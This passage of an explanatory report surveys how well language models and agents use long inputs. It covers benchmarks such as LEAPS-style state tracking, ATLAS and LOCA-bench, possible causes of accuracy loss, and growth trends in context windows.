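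The simplest state-tracking task is based on the cups-and-balls game. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls under them. The text lists a series of swaps ("on table 58, swap cups..."), and the model must say where the balls on one table end up. A person with pen and paper could do this perfectly, given enough time. A more realistic task uses the history of real software projects. The model is given some files as they stood at the start of a month, followed by a long series of edits, and must write out three to five lines as they stand at the end. The test covers only lines that changed, so a model gets no credit for copying the original.

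One pattern-learning task gives the model a long record of a top chess player's games and asks for the player's next move in a position that is new to that player. A longer record provides more evidence and should make prediction easier, whereas a longer list of swaps makes the problem harder. So if a model gets worse at pattern learning as the text gets longer, that is more clearly a failure to handle long text.

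Yen and colleagues tested 30 models with inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were nearly perfect at retrieval. But they often did no better than naive strategies, and sometimes did worse, in the cup game, a similar game with piles of coins, and a simulated market. The naive strategy in the coin game is to answer that nothing has changed, and a model that tracks the coins badly can score lower than that.

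These three tasks at the greatest length are the worst case. The table averages all six tasks for each ability at shorter lengths. Its scores are scaled so that zero is the average of all models at all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
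| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base version | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning version | 0.97 | −0.93 | −0.44 | −1.26 |
| Naive strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

At 128,000 tokens, the frontier models still clearly outperformed the naive strategies. Their performance fell much more in state tracking than in pattern learning, as expected if part of the drop comes from the longer chain of changes.

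Among the open models, reasoning versions often did worse than their base versions, which are the models before the extra training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason. The two Qwen rows show that its reasoning version was better at state tracking with 8,000 tokens of input but much worse with 128,000. Yen and colleagues allowed 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, and Qwen tended to use them to write out the swaps one by one, which works only when the list is short. In one case it had reached swap number 817 when it hit the limit. Doubling the limit to 32,000 brought little further gain, but that is still far too few tokens to write out the lists in that experiment, which were 64,000 or 128,000 tokens long. In pattern learning, some models also settled on a rule too early. GPT-OSS-120B based its rule on two examples where the answer matched the last number and ignored the rest.

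The frontier models answered only 50 questions per task. A score of 50% would therefore have a margin of error of about 14 points, so small differences between these models mean little. They also ran at medium reasoning effort. All models were told not to rely on code, though a model that could run code would solve the cup game with a short program. The rule makes sense for testing what a model can do by reading, since no simple program can track who knows what in a novel or a negotiation, but it makes the results a poor predictor of how models with tools would handle well-structured records.

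### Why answers get worse

One explanation is that added passages compete for attention, a point Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind has also made, as The Decoder reported. Dhara and Sheth give a formula for this. If a model spread its attention evenly, evidence of length s in a text of length L would receive s/L of it, and if the answer required k separate pieces of evidence, the chance of success would shrink in proportion to (s/L)^k. Their 256 tokens of evidence would get an eighth of the attention in a text of 2,048 tokens, and the chance of success on a two-step question would fall by a further factor of eight. GPT-4.1 lost about a tenth of its accuracy on the simple questions and about half on the two-step ones. The formula correctly predicts that two-step questions suffer more, but it greatly overstates the losses because trained models don't spread their attention evenly. Competition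 for attention also can't explain why accuracy fell even when Du and colleagues completely blocked attention to the filler.

Distractors add length, and the model also has to rule each one out. When Chroma examined wrong answers, two of its four distractors appeared in them far more often than the others. These models had answered from the wrong passage. GPT models did this most often, and their wrong answers were worded confidently. But distractors can't explain the losses that Du and colleagues measured with blank filler.

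The position of the evidence is a third possible explanation. Earlier research found that models make least use of facts in the middle of a text ("lost in the middle"). Chroma found no notable difference between its 11 needle positions, so the effect depends on the task or has faded in newer models. Du and colleagues also moved the evidence right next to the question and put up to 30,000 blanks before both, and accuracy still fell by as much as 20%. They suggest that models learn a positional bias in training, which would make even familiar material harder to use in an unfamiliar position.

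In state tracking, small errors can also compound. A model that applies each change correctly 99.99% of the time will get through 10,000 changes without a mistake in only 37% of cases (0.9999^10,000). To reach 90%, it would need to apply each change correctly 99.999% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, that every change matters and that no later step repairs a mistake. In real tasks, mistakes often do less damage. In the cup game, only about one swap in a hundred concerns the table in question. In the coin game, a missed coin leaves one pile off by one, but a missed swap can misplace whole piles. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin game from 10% to 90%, scores on shorter texts fell by as much as half, as we would expect if errors compound.

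Another of their experiments fits less well. When they listed the orders in the simulated market from last to first, most scores changed by less than three points. This reversal should disrupt a model that tracks the market step by step, so the models they tested this way may not have been doing that.

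## Differences between models, growth over time and long tasks

### Epoch AI's estimate of growth

In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast context windows were growing and how fast models were getting better at using them. It collected the window sizes of 123 models and fitted a trend to those whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out. The longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold.

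To measure how well models use their context windows, Epoch AI calculated each model's 80% length, the input length at which its accuracy falls to 80%. It took scores at different lengths from Fiction.LiveBench and from the version of MRCR with two identical requests. For each model and test, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of length and found where the line crosses 80%. On such a line, accuracy falls by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in length. For example, a model that scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 75% at 100,000 loses 20 points over two tenfold increases, or 10 points for each. Falling 15 points to 80% takes 1.5 tenfold increases, so the model's 80% length is 1,000 × 10^1.5, or about 32,000 tokens.

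Epoch AI averaged the results of the two tests. Only 30 models had scores on both. For the others, it estimated the missing length from the one it had, although the two were only loosely related. Among the top models, the 80% length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The fitted trend was growth of about 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

The interval is so wide partly because the data covered less than a year. Epoch AI also warns that Fiction.LiveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the longest 80% lengths are extrapolations. The result also depends on the version of MRCR. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the longest 80% length, about 877,000 tokens, but it scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens when the conversation contained eight identical requests instead of two.

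Epoch AI's data suggest that even the 250-fold figure is too high. The first ten models with scores automatically counted as the ten best so far, so the trend starts with some very weak results, such as 57 tokens for Qwen Turbo. The record rose 128-fold, from about 6,900 tokens in September 2024 to 877,000 in June 2025.

Small differences in accuracy can also change the 80% length a lot. In the example above, five extra points at both lengths would raise it from 32,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the margin of error on Fiction.LiveBench is about ten points. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with the date 03-25 in their names, have 80% lengths of about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. Models clearly improved a great deal in this period, but the 80% length for any one model is very rough.

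Llama 4 Scout has the longest window in the data, ten million tokens, but an 80% length of only 464 tokens. It scores below 80% on all but the shortest inputs because the questions are hard for it at any length, not because it breaks down after a page of text. The measure therefore mixes general ability with the ability to handle length, a complaint Yang and colleagues made about other benchmarks. Reasoning also raises the 80% length. Claude Opus 4's was about 2,500 tokens in its standard version and 10,600 in a version that apparently had 8,000 tokens for reasoning.

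### Growth since 2025

Context windows are no longer growing 30-fold a year. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of two million tokens in 2024, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Agentpedia gives the same size for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cost is probably one reason for the slowdown. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but didn't release it because it cost too much to run.

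Models have become much better at finding things within those windows. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million. The test was MRCR with eight identical requests, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could manage only at 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. If the two versions of the test are comparable, the length at which the best model stays above 80% grew at least 64-fold in 15 months. The increase could be larger, because GPT-6 Astra was still far above 80% at the limit of its window.

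In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison concluded that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long texts. He was right to limit the claim to one challenge, since GPT-5.6 Sol did well on MRCR at up to 512,000 tokens but was among the models that struggled with the LEAPS cup game at that length.

Results on GraphWalks, which tests whether models can follow links through a network, also depend on the type of question. Agentpedia reports figures from Anthropic's system card of June 2026, scored with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers. On questions that required searching outwards from a starting point, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the codes that link directly to a given one. It could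 therefore use a text of that length, and most of the points it lost on the search questions came from having to follow several links in a row.

Readers can't use these figures to rank the developers, because OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. Comparing the developers requires a test that uses the same texts for every model.

### ATLAS: the same tests at eight lengths

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 tokens to a million. The benchmark combines existing tests, some extended to new lengths. Three measure basic operations: MRCR with eight identical requests, a test of combining scattered facts, and GraphWalks. Four more measure practical uses: answering questions from documents, learning from examples in the input, understanding code and remembering long conversations. A third group, LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, keeps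 its texts at their original lengths.

For each test with adjustable length, Huang and colleagues compute the area under the length curve. If ℓ₀ to ℓₙ are the lengths and sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, the result is

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀).

This average weights each interval between two lengths by its size in tokens. The interval from 512,000 to a million tokens covers about 524,000 of the 1,040,000 tokens in the full range, so it gets half the weight. All the intervals up to 128,000 tokens together get only 12%. A model that scores 90 at every length up to 512,000 tokens and 50 at a million gets about 80.

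The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three group scores, so a weak group lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Group scores of 90, 90 and 30 give 54 instead of 70. Huang and colleagues calculate the overall score once for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and once for lengths up to a million. The table shows seven of the models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Score up to 128K | Score up to 1M | Loss |
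|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2nd) | 70.6 (1st) | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 (1st) | 68.5 (2nd) | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3rd) | 67.8 (3rd) | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 (7th) | 63.1 (5th) | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4th) | 58.2 (8th) | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 (10th) | 51.9 (11th) | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 (25th) | 15.8 (26th) | 60.5% |

The average loss across all 26 models was 24.3%, and seven models moved by at least two ranks. The change at the top means little, because the margins of error are about 1.5 points and the two leaders were practically even at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's loss of more than 15 points is far too large to be due to chance.

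But some of GPT-5.2's loss probably comes from missing text rather than poor comprehension. When a text was too long for a model's window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lists GPT-5.2's window as 400,000 tokens, so the model never received all of the texts at the two longest lengths, which dominate the score. Its results on the separate tests fit this explanation. Its score for answering questions from documents fell from 74.9 to 30.5, as one would expect if the cut removed many of the relevant passages. Its score for learning from examples was still 98.0, and a cut does little harm to that task because the model can learn the same thing from the remaining examples.

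The cut probably does not explain the whole drop. On MRCR, GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a window of about a million tokens, fell almost as far, from 85.0 to 49.7.

The largest loss in the table has the same problem. GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have windows of 200,000 tokens. When the texts grew from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and no longer fit, GLM-4.7's score dropped from 30.1 to 7.0 and Opus 4.5's from 66.4 to 54.4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such drops reflect both weak reading and texts that don't fit. The drops are still useful to someone who has to process a million tokens at once, since a small window is a real limitation, but they are a poor measure of how well a model understands the text it receives.

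The losses would be larger without LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, whose scores are the same in both columns. On the three basic operations alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 23%, about twice its overall loss.

Huang and colleagues also found that models which reason before answering tended to lose less of their score as texts got longer. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost under 25%, while the models without reasoning lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. They caution that this is only a correlation, and the three models they tested both with and without reasoning give further reason for doubt. Reasoning raised all three models' scores at both lengths, but it did not consistently reduce the loss. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 lost a larger share of their score with reasoning than without, and only Kimi K2.5 lost a smaller one.

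Models also rank differently depending on the task. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic operations and 12th on the practical uses, while Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th and sixth, respectively. Rankings for code and MRCR were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so a company that wants a model to work on a large program would learn very little from MRCR scores.

### LOCA-bench: agents with more to read

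An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a spreadsheet. It has to find the relevant text itself, and everything it looks up goes into its context window.

Zeng and colleagues built LOCA-bench to test how agents perform as the amount of material grows. In one of its 15 tasks, the agent must collect the dates of a student's final exams from a university's course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program adds courses, announcements and emails until reading everything relevant would take a set number of tokens, from 8,000 to 256,000. Each task has five versions at each length, for 75 trials per length, and a script checks whether the final spreadsheet or database is correct. The table shows the percentage of trials that five models completed.

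| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Small context windows explain part of the decline. DeepSeek's context window holds 130,000 tokens, and when it overflowed, the software dropped the oldest material. Claude Opus 4.5 often had to look up the same information again, and at 128,000 tokens it used an average of 433,000 tokens per task. Gemini 3 Flash can hold over a million tokens, but it also failed most of the longer tasks.

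Agents with more to read often stopped too early. One agent, asked to find all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria, stopped after fetching the first 100 and finding no match, although the shop had more than 200. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models made barely more tool calls as the material grew. Other agents forgot instructions about a file's format or miscopied facts they had already found. One correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

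In LOCA-bench, the instructions stay the same as the material grows, but the task changes a little. More courses can mean more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the whole trial, so small errors compound as they do in state tracking. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably agents complete larger jobs, of which reading is only a part.

### Does weak comprehension limit long tasks?

A project that takes weeks produces far more material than a context window can hold. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens would cover about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, assuming two images a second at 250 tokens each. Text needs far fewer tokens, but everything an office worker reads and thinks in a year might still total 35 million. An agent that can't use its earlier experience may repeat mistakes or undo a decision because it no longer has the reason for it. Epoch AI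 also says that agents can go wrong long before the window is full. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, models sometimes lose large sums that way. On this view, weak comprehension of long texts limits how long an agent can work usefully.

The main reply is that an agent doesn't need everything in its window at once. In many long tasks, each step depends only on the result of the one before. For the rest, an agent can keep notes, summarise its earlier work, search old records or write a program to process them. OpenAI added such a system to Codex, its coding agent, along with GPT-6 Astra. Codex used to summarise a session whenever the window filled up, and each summary could leave out details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With the new system, the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the old windows for anything missing from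 the notes.

Zeng and colleagues tested several of these methods on tasks with 128,000 tokens of material. The table gives the percentage of trials completed.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Summarising earlier work | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Keeping notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Calling tools from a program | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

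With 75 trials, the margin of error is about 11 points for GPT-5.2, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The evidence for running code is stronger, because it helped all three models and Claude Opus 4.5 as well. A program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue and return only the matching products, so the rest never enters the context window. Running code still recovered only a fifth to a third of what the three models had lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. More elaborate software can even lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework, where it started helper agents without giving them the tools they needed.

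Writing useful notes and summaries also requires comprehension, since the agent has to recognise what will matter later. In the boathouse story, a summary of the first chapter might well mention the key and the teapot but leave out that Tomas was watching, and without that detail nobody could work out where he will look. Searching the full text helps only if the agent realises that something is missing.

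Agents complete tasks long enough to suggest that the limit is at least not strict. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts if the model succeeds at it half the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5 can work on tasks lasting days that earlier models couldn't sustain. Anthropic also says that the model stays focused over millions of tokens, which is more than its context window holds, and produces better work when it uses its own notes. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots.

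These are a developer's descriptions of its own product, but they fit the broader pattern. Context windows have stayed at around a million tokens while agents have taken on longer tasks, so window size can't be what limits the length of those tasks.

It is harder to tell from these measurements whether comprehension limits some kinds of long work. A time horizon is based on how long a task takes people, not on how much earlier material the task depends on. A programming task may take an expert a whole day but require only a few files, while a ten-minute answer to a client may depend on two years of letters. An agent could get much better at the first kind of task by becoming more skilled and making fewer mistakes, without getting better at reading long texts. LOCA-bench is closer to the second kind, and the models of late 2025 failed on it most of the time once the material reached 128,000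 tokens.
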